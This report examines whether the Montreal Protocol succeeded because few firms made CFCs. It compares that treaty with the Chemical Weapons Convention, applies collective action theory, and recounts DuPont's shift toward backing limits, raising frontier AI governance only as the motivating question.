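# Number of producers and treaty success: the Montreal Protocol, the Chemical Weapons Convention and AI

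## The two treaties and what counts as a producer

The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer is a 1987 treaty that ended nearly all production of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), industrial gases that destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a disarmament treaty, in force since 1997, that bans chemical weapons and opens parts of the civilian chemical industry to international inspection. Both treaties bind the states that accept them, which are called parties. The European Union is also a party to the Protocol. Both treaties deal with chemicals that private companies make and sell for ordinary purposes. The number of companies differs greatly between the two cases, and a common explanation of the Protocol's success is that few companies made CFCs.

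### CFCs and the Montreal Protocol

CFCs hardly burn, have low toxicity and react with almost nothing. Manufacturers first sold them as refrigerants to replace flammable or deadly gases, and later as the propellant in spray cans. By 1968 customers were buying 2.3 billion CFC-powered aerosol cans a year, according to Visionlearning's *Scientific Research*, a teaching text. *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (2012), a history of the treaty by the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), lists many other uses. CFCs cooled houses and food and were in the foam of mattresses, pillows and car dashboards. Dry cleaners and metalworkers used them and related chemicals as solvents.

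The stability that made CFCs useful also made them dangerous. In June 1974 F. Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina, chemists at the University of California at Irvine, hypothesized in *Nature* that CFCs destroy ozone. CFCs do not break down near the ground, so they drift up into the stratosphere, where the ozone layer filters out harmful ultraviolet radiation from the sun. There the radiation splits the CFC molecules and frees chlorine atoms. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, loses it to a free oxygen atom, and can then react with another ozone molecule. According to UNEP, Rowland and Molina estimated that a single chlorine atom could destroy as many as 100,000 ozone molecules. With less ozone, more ultraviolet radiation reaches the ground, where it causes skin cancer and damages crops.

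This remained a theory for a decade, but some governments acted on it anyway. The United States banned non-essential CFC aerosols in 1978, and Canada, the Netherlands and Sweden passed their own bans, while the rest of Europe continued to use CFC aerosols (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018, *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances*). Worldwide CFC use kept growing. In March 1985 governments agreed on the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, a framework for research and cooperation that set no limits on CFCs.

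Two months later, Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin (1985) of the British Antarctic Survey reported in *Large losses of total ozone in Antarctica reveal seasonal ClOx/NOx interaction* that ozone over Antarctica was falling sharply every spring. Models had suggested that total ozone would change little for at least another decade. By 1984 the ozone layer above the Halley research station was only about two-thirds as thick as in earlier decades, according to *The story behind the discovery of the ozone hole* by UKRI, Britain's public research funder. The measurements did not prove that CFCs were the cause, and the question was still unsettled when negotiations on a binding treaty began. But the "ozone hole" attracted wide public attention, and calls for limits on CFCs grew much stronger.

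On 16 September 1987, 24 countries and the European Economic Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which entered into force in 1989. The original control measures, reproduced in UNEP's *Article 2*, required each party to freeze its production and consumption of CFCs at 1986 levels, then cut both to 80 per cent of those levels from July 1993 and to 50 per cent from July 1998. According to the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's explainer *Are there controls on the production of ozone-depleting substances?*, the parties agreed in London in 1990 to replace the 50 per cent cut with a complete phase-out, due by 2000 in developed countries and by 2010 in developing ones. In Copenhagen in 1992, they brought the developed countries' deadline forward to 1996.

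The *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), with its later changes, sets CFC production and consumption at zero from 1 January 1996, except for uses that the parties agree are essential. A second exception let producing countries keep making limited amounts for developing countries until 2010.

NOAA's projections of the chlorine and bromine available to destroy ozone show that the 1987 and 1990 terms would have slowed the build-up considerably, but that levels fall over the long term only when the 1992 changes are included. An explanation of the treaty's success therefore needs to cover the later move from half to zero as well as the signing in 1987. UNEP reports that by 2011 the parties had together cut their consumption of ozone-depleting substances by about 98 per cent. The Protocol now has 198 parties, including every state in the world.

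### The Chemical Weapons Convention

Parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention may not develop, make, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons. They must also destroy any they hold, along with the facilities that made them. Governments took some twenty years to negotiate the 1993 text, which took effect in 1997. John Walker, who worked on the treaty in the British Foreign Office from 1985 to 2020, writes in *Lessons from the Chemical Weapons Convention Negotiations and Implementation* (2024) that it was meant to destroy the existing weapons and weapons plants and, equally important in his view, to stop the weapons from coming back.

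That second purpose involves civilian industry. Chemical companies now make phosgene, which killed soldiers in the First World War, in bulk as an ingredient of polycarbonate plastic and polyurethane foam. A government that destroyed all its phosgene shells would still have phosgene plants and need them, so the Convention defines a chemical weapon largely by purpose. A toxic chemical falls under the ban unless its owner intends it for a permitted use, such as manufacturing or medicine, and holds it in a type and quantity that fit that use.

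Inspectors can see a plant, its equipment and its records, but not its purpose. The negotiators therefore settled on declarations, in which each state formally reports its relevant facilities and activities, and on inspections by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the body that verifies compliance. Walker writes that they concluded it was neither practical nor politically achievable to cover every site that might be relevant. So they added challenge inspections, which one party can demand at short notice at any site in another.

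Under the Montreal Protocol, governments could aim to end CFC production because other chemicals and methods could replace CFCs. But no one expects the world to give up the chemical industry's products, so under the Chemical Weapons Convention most chemical makers stay in business and some are monitored indefinitely.

The treaties also differ in how reporting works. Under the Protocol's original rule, set out in UNEP's *Article 7*, each party sends the treaty's secretariat its production, import and export figures within nine months of the end of each year. A committee of party representatives then reviews the figures. Under the Convention, national laws let governments collect information from companies for their declarations, and international inspectors then check on site.

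| | Montreal Protocol | Chemical Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|
| What it controls | Each party's production and consumption of listed ozone-depleting substances | Chemical weapons, which it bans, and civilian facilities that make or use relevant chemicals |
| Who reports | Each party, every year, to the secretariat | Each party, through declarations to the OPCW |
| Who checks | An Implementation Committee of party representatives, working from the reported figures | OPCW inspectors, on site |

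### Firms, plants, states and users

For either treaty, there are at least three ways to count producers, and the number of users is often mistaken for one of these counts.

A firm is a company that makes the controlled thing. It decides what to invest in, lobbies its government, and may change its position on regulation. A plant is a physical site where the thing is made, so it is what an inspector visits. One firm may own many plants in several countries, and two firms may own one plant through a joint venture. A state signs the treaty, passes the laws that carry it out, and answers to the other parties for what happens on its territory. Users buy or use the product.

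The word "producer" is best kept for firms, since the usual argument about Montreal concerns firms. The treaty's limits, however, apply to "each Party producing one or more of these substances", and a party is a state. A claim that the Protocol had few producers could therefore refer to companies or countries, and the two counts need not change together. If a firm closes two of its three plants and expands the third, the number of firms stays the same, but the number of producing states may fall if the plants were in different countries. The Protocol provides for such cases by letting one party transfer part of its production allowance to another.

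In the 1970s, a small number of chemical firms made the CFC gas used in hairspray cans. A larger number of consumer-goods companies, among them Gillette and SC Johnson, sold products in spray cans, which shops then sold to hundreds of millions of households. A government that wanted less CFC in the air could in principle have regulated what people used at home. It could also have regulated the brands, roughly as the United States did in 1978 when it banned most CFC aerosols, or the makers of the gas. Regulating the makers is a supply-side control, a rule that limits makers or suppliers and leaves the many users alone.

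The Montreal Protocol defines production as the amount made, minus any amount destroyed by approved methods and any amount used up entirely in making other chemicals. It defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports. If a country makes 100 tonnes of a CFC in a year, destroys 5 and turns 25 into other chemicals, its production under the treaty is 70 tonnes. If it also imports 10 tonnes and exports 30, its consumption is 50 tonnes. Officials can calculate both figures from factory and customs records, so even the limit on consumption does not depend on finding the consumers.

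Counting by owner rather than by location can also change how concentrated an industry looks. Andersen and colleagues point out that when the Protocol was new, factories belonging to multinational companies used a significant share of the ozone-depleting substances consumed in developing countries. Some of these companies had their headquarters in countries that were already parties, and some were making goods for export to developed countries. This use looks much more concentrated, and easier for the first parties to influence, when it is counted by owner than when it is counted by factory location. These factories used the chemicals rather than making them, but plants that make them can also be spread across many countries while belonging to a few owners.

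Only a handful of states have declared chemical weapons stockpiles, but thousands of civilian plants have some relevance to the ban. People who call the chemical case "dispersed" are counting plants, while those who call the CFC case "concentrated" are usually counting firms. A fair comparison of the two treaties would count the same thing in both.

### The claim that few producers made Montreal succeed

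This report examines the claim that the Montreal Protocol succeeded because few firms made CFCs. Adil Najam, a scholar of global policy at Boston University, gives a careful version in *We Solved the Ozone Hole Problem 40 Years Ago*, an article published by GESDA, a Geneva foundation for science diplomacy. He argues that a small number of companies made CFCs, and that once the American firm DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's supply, accepted a phase-out, the rest of the industry could follow. A popular version puts the number of firms at about a dozen.

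Najam also credits the substitutes that the large firms expected to sell, the extra time that developing countries received and the fund that helped pay their costs. On this account, the small number of firms helped. The fact that there were few firms isn't enough to show that their number was decisive. That depends on whether the treaty would have failed with fifty CFC producers that each had a substitute to sell, and whether it would have succeeded with only five that had none.

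Other explanations for the Montreal Protocol's success focus on one state or a group of states. Sunstein (2007), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, attributes it largely to decisions the United States made by comparing domestic costs and benefits. On this account, the country stood to lose so much from a thinner ozone layer that the required cuts would have been worth making even if no other state had joined. Sunstein also credits American companies with leading the development of substitutes. DeSombre (2000), in *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol*, argues that the industrial countries most worried about ozone loss were also the most responsible for it, so they were willing to regulate their own industries. DeSombre adds that the chemicals were specific and man-made, and warns that lessons from the case need care.

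None of this refutes the claim about firms. A government that has already decided to act may still find it far easier to deal with a few companies than with hundreds. But in 1987 there were few firms, few producing states and a short list of chemicals, so evidence that one of these helped the treaty can easily be mistaken for evidence that another did.

People ask the question about AI because few firms now build frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given date, but more firms and states are becoming able to build advanced systems. Some writers already draw on the Chemical Weapons Convention. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) takes it as a model because AI infrastructure, like a chemical plant, can serve both useful and catastrophic ends. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) lists the convention's challenge inspections among the methods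 an AI agreement could adopt.

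## Why the number of producers should affect a treaty

The expectation that a treaty will do better with few producers comes from the theory of collective action, which deals with groups whose members would all gain if everyone contributed, but where each gains more by leaving the work to the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* quotes David Hume's eighteenth-century version. Two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they share, because each can see that the project fails if he doesn't do his part. A thousand people can hardly do the same, since each looks for an excuse to leave the work to the rest. Economists call someone who enjoys the result without contributing a free rider. A country can easily free ride on efforts to protect the ozone layer, because the layer protects every country, including one that keeps making CFCs while the others stop.

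### Olson on small groups

In *The Logic of Collective Action*, the economist Mancur Olson (1965) turned this observation into a general argument about collective goods, which benefit every member of a group whether or not that member contributed. One member will provide such a good alone if his share of the benefit is worth more than the whole cost. Olson's example is a group of property owners who want a tax cut. If a campaign for the cut costs $20,000, an owner with a quarter of the group's property, who gets a quarter of the savings, gains by paying for the whole campaign when it saves the group more than $80,000. If a hundred owners have equal holdings, each gets 1 per cent of the savings, which must exceed $2 million before any one of them would pay alone.

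Olson called a group "privileged" if at least one member would provide the shared benefit alone. In an "intermediate" group nobody would, but the members are few enough to notice whether the others are contributing, and they may or may not act together. In a very large group, which he called "latent", nobody notices a missing contribution, so the members don't act together unless someone forces them to or rewards those who take part. Large groups are also harder to organise.

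Some of Olson's evidence concerns committees. He cites a study by John James, who found that subgroups that took action at a large bank averaged 6.5 members, while those that did not averaged 14. This is only loosely comparable to treaties, because a bank can choose how big its committees are, while treaty negotiators have to deal with whichever states make the chemical.

Firms that compete for customers become allies when they want something from a government, such as lower taxes or a tariff. By Olson's reasoning, five firms will organise more easily than five hundred, and they can do so as easily to block a treaty as to support one. An industry with few firms should therefore be more effective politically, but we can't predict from the number of firms which side it will take.

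### The smallest coalition that gains

Olson did not say how small a group has to be. Thomas Schelling (1973) offered a way to work this out in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*. He considered people in identical positions who face an either-or choice, such as whether to join an agreement, and defined k as the number who must join before the joiners are better off than if nobody had joined. Russell Hardin, the political theorist who wrote the Stanford entry, built on this idea in his 1982 book *Collective Action*. According to Wikisum's *Hardin*, a set of student notes on the book, he argued that Olson confused matters by stressing group size, and that the outcome depends on k.

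In *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1998), the economist Scott Barrett applied this kind of reasoning to treaties. No court or police force can make a sovereign state join a treaty, so the treaty has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each member must be better off inside it than outside. Barrett deliberately limited the theory to states, because firms that are legally allowed to cooperate can sign a contract and have a court enforce it, which states can't do.

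In the simplest version of the model, each state that cuts its production bears a cost c and gives every state, including itself, a benefit b, which is smaller than c. A state that cuts alone therefore loses c − b. If s states cut, each of them gets s × b − c, and each of the other states gets s × b. The smallest coalition that at least breaks even has k members, where k is the lowest whole number for which k × b is at least c.

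Suppose that ten states make a chemical, and that each cut costs the state making it 10 and gives every state a benefit of 3. If three states cut, each gets a benefit of 9, which is less than the 10 it spent. If four cut, each gets 12, which is more than 10, so k is four.

| States that cut | Result for each state that cuts | Result for each state that stays out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 3 | −1 | 9 |
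| 4 | 2 | 12 |
| 5 | 5 | 15 |
| 9 | 17 | 27 |
| 10 | 20 | – |

A coalition of four is stable. If one member leaves, the remaining three would each lose 1 by carrying on, so they stop, and the state that left gets 0 instead of 2. No outsider wants to join either, because it would get 5 as a fifth member and already gets 12 by staying out.

A coalition of five is unstable because if one member leaves, the other four still gain by cutting and so continue. The leaver's result rises from 5 to 12, since it saves the cost of 10 and gives up a benefit of only 3, for a net gain of 7 (c − b). The same applies to any larger coalition. All ten states would be far better off with full cooperation, at 20 each, but any one of them could then get 27 by leaving.

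According to the Stanford entry, the members can't simply punish the free riders by ending their own cuts. If four states are cutting and six are not, the four hurt themselves by stopping.

### Cost, benefit and size

In this example the coalition has four members whether ten states make the chemical or a hundred. If only four states make it, all of them join, but with ten producers six free-ride, and with a hundred, 96 do. The coalition's size depends on the ratio of cost to benefit, while the total number of producers determines how much of the problem the coalition leaves untouched. The number matters even if new producers only divide up the same output. Suppose twenty states each make half as much as the ten did. A cut now costs 5 and brings a benefit of 1.5, so the coalition still has four members, but they account for a fifth of production instead of two-fifths.

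"Small" can therefore mean very different numbers. In one of Barrett's examples, a cut costs a country 4 and brings every country a benefit of 3, and even three countries are too many for full cooperation. In another, the cost is 149 and the benefit 1, and 150 countries can all cooperate, because each is needed for the others to come out ahead. But each country gains only 1, the difference between the 150 it receives and the 149 its own cut costs. Barrett concludes that a treaty of this kind can keep every country cooperating only when the total gains are small, and therefore when a treaty is least needed.

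In the model, a fall in costs can increase the number of free riders. If a new substitute reduced the cost of a cut from 10 to 4 in the ten-state example, two states would be enough for a coalition, and the number of free riders would rise from six to eight. If the cost fell further, to 2, it would be below the benefit of 3, and every state would cut on its own without a treaty. Barrett thinks the rich countries' ban on ozone-depleting chemicals fits this last case, much as Sunstein does for the United States. In Barrett's view, the Montreal Protocol's real tasks were to make a ban attractive to poorer countries and to keep production from moving to countries outside the treaty.

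The model so far treats all states as equal, and they rarely are. Schelling notes that one can sometimes treat a larger participant as a coalition that has already formed. Suppose that four of the ten states merge. Ending all its production costs the new state 40, but each of its four cuts is worth 12 to its larger population, for a total of 48. It will therefore act even if nobody else does. Olson expected unequal groups to do better for this reason, though at the large members' expense. Once the largest member has acted, the others get the benefit free and have little reason to add to it. He called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small, and suggested it could help explain why large countries pay more than their share in NATO and the United Nations.

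A treaty among two hundred states may depend on three or four of them, if those few account for most of the production and have enough at stake. Counting the producing states would miss this, and so would counting firms without regard to their size.

How much each country gains from a cut can also depend on how many others share the benefit. A lighthouse is worth as much to each shipowner however many others use it, so the number needed to pay for it doesn't grow with the fleet. But if the government sets aside a fixed sum for the tax savings in Olson's example, each additional owner makes every share smaller, and more owners have to contribute before contributing is worthwhile. The ozone layer is like the lighthouse because protecting one country doesn't reduce the protection others get.

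### Making it costly to stay out

A state gains c − b by leaving a coalition larger than k. A treaty can remove this incentive by making outsiders lose at least that much, for instance by having members refuse to trade with them. In the ten-state example, this loss must be at least 7. If outsiders lose 8, a state would get 27 − 8 = 19 by leaving the full coalition, less than the 20 it gets as a member, so it stays.

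A few states may not be able to inflict a loss large enough to make outsiders join. Suppose that each member that refuses to trade with an outsider causes it a loss of 1. Four members can then impose a loss of only 4, which outsiders will accept. Once eight states have joined, the loss is 8 and the last two join. Barrett (2000), in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, describes joining under such a threat as a coordination problem, because each state prefers to join if enough others do. The hardest part is then reaching the tipping point, after which more members make the treaty stronger.

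The threat also has to be believable, and refusing trade usually hurts both sides. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, warns that more severe penalties are typically less credible. Eichner and Pethig (2015), in *Forging a Global Environmental Agreement through Trade Sanctions on Free Riders?*, modelled two groups of countries that differed in fuel demand and environmental damage. They found that the threat of an embargo sometimes held together a global agreement that would otherwise have collapsed, but in other cases was unnecessary, useless or harmful. Altiorem's *Trade sanctions and the stability of climate coalitions*, a summary of research on climate agreements, reports that sanctions can enlarge coalitions that are already large, but that small coalitions may break up if the targeted countries retaliate.

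### Producers that do not exist yet

All these calculations treat the list of producers as fixed. But limiting a product makes it scarcer and raises its price. This gives anyone outside the agreement who can make the product more reason to do so, including firms and states that have never made it before.

Olson analyzed this problem for firms that agree to restrict their output. The firms benefit from a higher price, but buyers will take only a limited amount at that price, so every sale an outsider makes is one they lose. An outsider that can expand cheaply may keep taking their customers until none are left. Olson therefore argued that such agreements almost always need every firm in the market to take part, which lets each firm threaten to stay out unless it gets a better deal.

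The ten-state model shows how new producers can weaken a treaty. Suppose only these ten states make the chemical today, but others could start. If the newcomers' output cancels half of each cut, a cut is worth 1.5 to each state instead of 3, and the smallest coalition that gains rises from four to seven. If it cancels 70 per cent, a cut is worth only 0.9. The treaty would then fail even if all ten current producers joined, because each would give up 10 to gain 9.

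Schelling gives an example in which a modest increase in the number of owners makes a great difference. A harbour clogs when more than 40 vessels use it at once, and each owner who joins an agreement sails only a third of the time. With 100 owners, 90 have to join to keep the harbour clear, because they send out 30 vessels at a time and the other ten add 10. With 120 owners, every one has to join. With 121, the harbour clogs even if they all do.

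The number of producers that matters for a treaty includes everyone who could produce profitably at the price its limits create. An industry with five firms is easy to control if a sixth would need rare skills and years of construction. If a sixth could start within months using ordinary equipment, limiting the first five might do little more than move production elsewhere. The current number of producers is still some evidence of how hard entry is, since an industry may have few firms because entry is difficult. But it may also have few because the product has been too cheap for newcomers to make a profit, and a production limit raises the price.

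Some groups can keep newcomers out. Between 1930 and 1975, Iceland extended its claim over coastal fishing waters in steps from three miles to 200. Barrett writes that other countries eventually recognised the claim, and that Iceland could then deter foreign fishing and manage the stock better. A treaty on a manufactured product has no fishing zone to close, but it can deny newcomers a market. Barrett points out that the danger of production moving abroad, which economists call leakage, makes this threat more believable. Members that refuse to trade with outsiders protect their own cuts, so they have a reason to carry it out. The Montreal Protocol used such trade restrictions.

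### Cooperation in large groups

Many scholars think this theory is too pessimistic about large numbers of states. One objection from game theory is that any number of states can sustain cooperation by threatening to end it for good as soon as one cheats, if they deal with one another every year and care enough about the future. In the ten-state example, a state that cheated would get 27 for one year and nothing afterwards, which is worse than 20 every year.

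Barrett replies that the other nine states wouldn't carry out the threat. They each get 17 if they keep cutting without the cheat and 0 if they stop, so they would want to renegotiate, and the cheat can foresee this. Barrett proves that if threats must survive renegotiation, the largest group that can sustain full cooperation has 1 + c/b states, rounded down, which is again four in this example.

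Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argue that states keep their treaty promises mainly because of international norms, and that treaties rarely impose sanctions. Their critics Downs, Rocke and Barsoom answer that compliance is good because states avoid agreements that would require much of them. Barrett tested the point by assuming that every state keeps its promises perfectly. Under that assumption, the coalition in the simple model used here does not grow, because no norm obliges a state to make the promise. This is a serious difficulty for the Chayeses' view, but it concerns which states join, and their evidence that members tend to comply still stands.

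Schelling allows for more cooperation because a second coalition can form. If the first four states have committed themselves permanently, four of the remaining six can form another group and get 14 each instead of 12, leaving only two free riders. A first coalition of seven would be too large for this, because the three remaining states are too few to gain from forming their own group. The weakness of this argument is that it relies on permanent commitment, and sovereign states can usually withdraw from treaties.

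The sociologist Oliver (2014) challenges the starting point. Researchers have found more collective action in larger groups, and she thinks this makes sense because such groups have more resources and more potential contributors. They are also more likely to include someone with enough at stake to act alone. This fits Hardin's view that k matters more than total group size, and suggests that adding states to a negotiation can sometimes help.

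Institutions can also change members' incentives. Olson accepted that large groups can act if they reward or penalize individual members, and the Stanford entry gives the example of early trade unions, which offered members cheap group insurance. Payments to poorer states could play a similar part in a treaty, but each rich state would prefer that the others provided the money. Barrett argues that this happened under the Montreal Protocol, where getting rich countries to pay for cuts in developing countries became harder than getting them to cut their own production.

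## How few firms made CFCs and why the largest accepted limits

The industry's own records give the best count of CFC producers. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, an American trade body, collected production figures from manufacturers around the world and hired accountants, who added up the figures without checking them. Its *1981 World Production and Sales of Fluorocarbons FC-11 and FC-12* (1982) covers CFC-11 and CFC-12, the two most common types, and lists twenty reporting companies. One of them, Union Carbide, had stopped production in 1977, which leaves nineteen.

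### From nineteen firms to "about a dozen"

Five of the 19 were American and four were Japanese. Britain, France and West Germany had two each, and Canada, the Netherlands, Italy and Australia had one each. The association also listed 14 subsidiaries and joint ventures under their parent companies. DuPont, for example, had subsidiaries in the Netherlands, Argentina, Brazil and Mexico. Counting every company separately gives 33 producers in at least 15 countries.

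DuPont Canada has its own entry, and counting it as part of DuPont lowers the number of firms to eighteen. The Rapid Transition Alliance, which looks to past environmental successes for lessons on climate change, also counts eighteen in the early 1980s. It argues that having so few companies made agreement relatively easy.

Mergers then reduced the number of producers. *International Aspects of Restrictions on Ozone-Depleting Substances* (McDonald 1989), a report for the US Department of Energy, noted that the French firm Atochem had just bought Racon, the smallest American producer. Atochem's parent company was also bidding for Pennwalt, the third largest.

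"About a dozen" is too low for the number of firms that made CFCs, though it roughly fits the number that first pooled their testing of substitutes. The closest figure is in Falkner's *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, which reports that thirteen CFC producers founded two joint programmes in late 1987 and early 1988, soon after the Montreal Protocol was signed, to test the toxicity and environmental effects of possible substitutes. The programmes had seventeen members by the mid-1990s, so thirteen was probably never the size of the whole industry.

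All these counts also leave out producers that did not report to the association. Two Indian companies were still making CFCs in 1981, and two Argentine ones had stopped in 1979. The Soviet Union and Eastern Europe also produced CFCs, but the survey gives no number of plants or enterprises there.

### What share the reporting firms had

The survey's tables also give production in pounds, which converts to the following tonnages.

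| CFC-11 and CFC-12, thousand tonnes | 1974 | 1981 |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting companies | 813 | 638 |
| Four companies in India and Argentina | 2 | 1 |
| Soviet Union and Eastern Europe (estimate) | 36 | 120 |
| Total | 851 | 759 |
| Reporting companies' share | 95% | 84% |

Much of the fall from 95 to 84 per cent in the share held by the big Western and Japanese firms depends on an assumption about Soviet growth. Soviet authors had published production figures only for 1968 to 1975, when output grew by 18 per cent a year. The survey's compilers assumed that this growth continued, which multiplies output by 2.7 in six years. They then added 15 per cent for Eastern Europe and assumed that China made nothing. If Soviet and East European output had instead stayed at its 1975 level, the reporting companies would still have had 93 per cent of the total in 1981.

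The estimates also changed greatly from one year to the next. The Chemical Manufacturers Association's *1980 World Production and Sales of Fluorocarbons FC-11 and FC-12* (1981) had used a different method for the same countries. The new method raised the estimate of their total CFC-12 production up to 1980 by almost half and cut the estimate for CFC-11 by almost half. The reporting firms' own tonnages are much more certain. They show that these firms made at least five-sixths of the world's CFC-11 and CFC-12, unless Soviet production grew even faster than the compilers assumed or China was a substantial producer.

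Neither survey covers CFC-113, a solvent that electronics manufacturers used to clean circuit boards. In Japan it made up nearly half of CFC shipments in 1986. The shares above therefore describe the market for refrigerants, foams and spray cans better than the market for solvents.

DuPont, the largest producer, was well ahead of most other firms. By the mid-1970s it had more than half of American production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's, according to Maxwell and Briscoe's *There's Money in the Air* (1997). Its position had changed little a decade later. *DuPont Now Favors Controls on Chemicals Harming Earth's Ozone* (Rachel's Hazardous Waste News, 1986) put the company's share of world output at 20 to 25 per cent.

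Europe, however, produced more than any other region. McDonald gives the following output for the reporting companies in her last two years of data from before the treaty took effect.

| CFC-11 and CFC-12, thousand tonnes | 1986 | 1987 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Economic Community | 372 | 376 | 1.1% |
| United States | 238 | 242 | 1.7% |
| Other countries | 139 | 189 | 36.0% |
| Total | 749 | 807 | 7.7% |

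The European Community and the United States produced 81 per cent of this output in 1986 and 77 per cent in 1987. Nearly all the growth was outside them. A deal between the Community, the United States and a handful of companies could therefore cover most production in 1987, but their share was already shrinking.

### Why DuPont wanted limits by 1986

In the mid-1970s DuPont had good reason to oppose any restriction. CFCs were a growing business, and its size gave it lower costs than its rivals. In 1975 the company promised to stop production if credible research showed a significant threat to health or the environment. It also warned that industries connected with CFCs contributed $8 billion a year to the American economy and employed 200,000 people. It asked Congress and regulators to wait two or three years for better science.

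In June 1975 Johnson Wax, a large maker of household products, announced that it would stop using CFCs in its spray cans. Other brands followed, putting as much as a quarter of DuPont's CFC sales at risk before the federal ban of 1978. American producers were left with more capacity than they could use. Maxwell and Briscoe find that inflation-adjusted CFC prices then stayed flat for more than a decade, and that DuPont had to give its large customers substantial discounts. European producers such as Britain's ICI, however, kept selling CFCs for aerosols. By one estimate, American producers lost 20 per cent of the world market because of the ban.

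DuPont had looked for substitutes during this period, spending about $70 million in the second half of the 1970s, according to Falkner. Its chemists identified several candidates, but all were too toxic or too expensive. Pressure for regulation faded in the early 1980s, when new studies predicted less ozone loss and the Reagan administration showed little interest in further controls. DuPont then stopped the research. Richard Heckert, later its chairman, wrote that the substitutes "could never hope to compete because they were more expensive".

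If DuPont alone had switched to a more expensive chemical, its customers would have bought CFCs from its rivals. A substitute could make money only if something stopped every producer from selling CFCs.

The discovery of the ozone hole in 1985 made regulation of CFCs much more likely. By 1986 officials at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) were saying that only an immediate cut of 85 per cent in CFC production would stop chlorine from building up in the atmosphere. In June two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, modelled what would happen if CFC production kept growing, as the company now expected. Almost every scenario led to significant ozone loss. Steed and Kevin Fay, who ran the industry's lobby group, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, concluded that strict American regulation was inevitable unless the industry acted first. The aerosol ban had already shown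 DuPont that purely American rules could hurt it, and an international limit would at least apply to its European competitors too.

DuPont's managers also expected the substitutes to be a better business than CFCs. They expected to charge five to ten times the price of CFC-11 and CFC-12. Buyers would probably pay this because the chemical was a small part of the cost of a refrigerator or an air conditioner. Fewer firms would be able to compete because making the substitutes required advanced chemical engineering and hundreds of millions of dollars in investment.

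Producers could make more profit from substitutes than from CFCs even if they sold far less. DuPont later planned to meet as much as 40 per cent of future CFC demand with HCFCs, close relatives of CFCs that do less damage to ozone. If a substitute sold for five times the price of CFCs, 40 tonnes of it would bring in twice as much money as 100 tonnes of CFCs. The new plants were expensive, so not all of the extra revenue would be profit.

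A limit on growth was enough for this plan at first, because manufacturers would hesitate to design new products around a chemical that might soon be in short supply. DuPont won over the user companies in the Alliance, waited for the Alliance to announce its change of position, and then declared its own support for international limits in September 1986.

### How far profit explains the change

DuPont's managers always said that they had followed the science. Maxwell and Briscoe accept that the science mattered, but argue that the company's economic interests and the threat of American regulation were just as necessary. DuPont officials helped them, so their account of the company's internal reasoning is unusually detailed, but it depends partly on what those officials chose to tell them.

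Some critics give a simpler explanation. *Du Pont*, a hostile case study of the company's strategy, quotes Mostafa Tolba, who headed UNEP during the negotiations. Tolba said in 1990 that the industry had supported the treaty because CFC patents had expired and a worldwide phase-out let companies sell more profitable compounds. DuPont officials told Maxwell and Briscoe that expiring patents had played no part in the decision.

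DuPont was counting on alternatives to CFCs that it did not yet know how to mass-produce. According to Falkner, it decided only in 1986 to revive its research, and it spent over $30 million on the search in 1988 and over $45 million in 1989. As late as 1988, observers did not expect any company to make HFC-134a, the main candidate for refrigerators, on a commercial scale before 1993. The Rapid Transition Alliance writes that DuPont had successfully developed alternatives by 1986, which is too early.

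The many risks in the new markets for CFC substitutes are one reason to doubt that profit fully explains DuPont's support for the treaty. *A critical review of the successful CFC phase-out* (Gareau, 2010) draws on a history of the ozone negotiations by Edward Parson, who points to these risks and thinks DuPont did not necessarily back the treaty to increase its profits. Parson agrees, though, that the new markets could plausibly suit the largest and most technically advanced producers better than the CFC market had. Gareau finds it hard to see DuPont's behaviour as anything other than a search for profit.

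The two views are easier to reconcile if one compares DuPont's bet on substitutes with the alternative, which was to keep selling a low-margin product that its own government seemed likely to restrict anyway. DuPont could prefer substitutes without believing they would be a great success. A mistake would also have done the company limited harm, since CFCs brought in only about 2 per cent of its revenue in 1987, whereas a firm that made only CFCs would have faced a very different choice.

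### Suspicious rivals and a reluctant leader

Steed tried to persuade the other large producers to follow DuPont, but the Europeans suspected that DuPont had made a breakthrough in substitutes and wanted a treaty that would help it take over the market. They eventually accepted the idea of a limit on world production, provided it was high enough to let output keep growing. Atochem opposed the treaty until the end of the negotiations.

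European producers had different interests in the short run. McDonald's figures show that the European Community exported 30 per cent of its CFC-11 and CFC-12 in 1986, and that spray cans accounted for more than half of its own consumption. Its companies had a large export trade to protect, but they could also make early cuts cheaply by giving up aerosols, as the Americans had already done. That would give them time to find substitutes for more difficult uses. DuPont made its support for the treaty conditional on assurances from American officials that the terms would not give European producers an advantage.

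The EPA and environmental groups called for a complete phase-out within a decade, while DuPont preferred 20 to 30 years. DuPont backed the 50 per cent cut agreed in Montreal partly because it expected American regulators to demand more if the negotiations failed.

The company was still resisting deeper cuts half a year after the signing. *Du Pont* reproduces a letter of 4 March 1988 in which Heckert told US senators that the evidence did not "point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions". On 15 March the Ozone Trends Panel, an international group of scientists, reported that ozone was already declining over the northern hemisphere, not only over Antarctica. McFarland was the panel's only member from industry. He and Steed recommended that DuPont all but end CFC production. Senior managers agreed in less than a week, and the company announced a phase-out on 24 March.

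DuPont presented its decision to stop making CFCs purely as a response to the evidence. Falkner thinks the company still had a choice, because the report did not call for any particular policy and most CFC users kept defending the limits agreed in Montreal. According to Maxwell and Briscoe, a DuPont vice-president also warned colleagues that another producer might announce its withdrawal first and take the credit. ICI's spokesman was unimpressed, and said it had been clear for some time that CFCs would eventually disappear.

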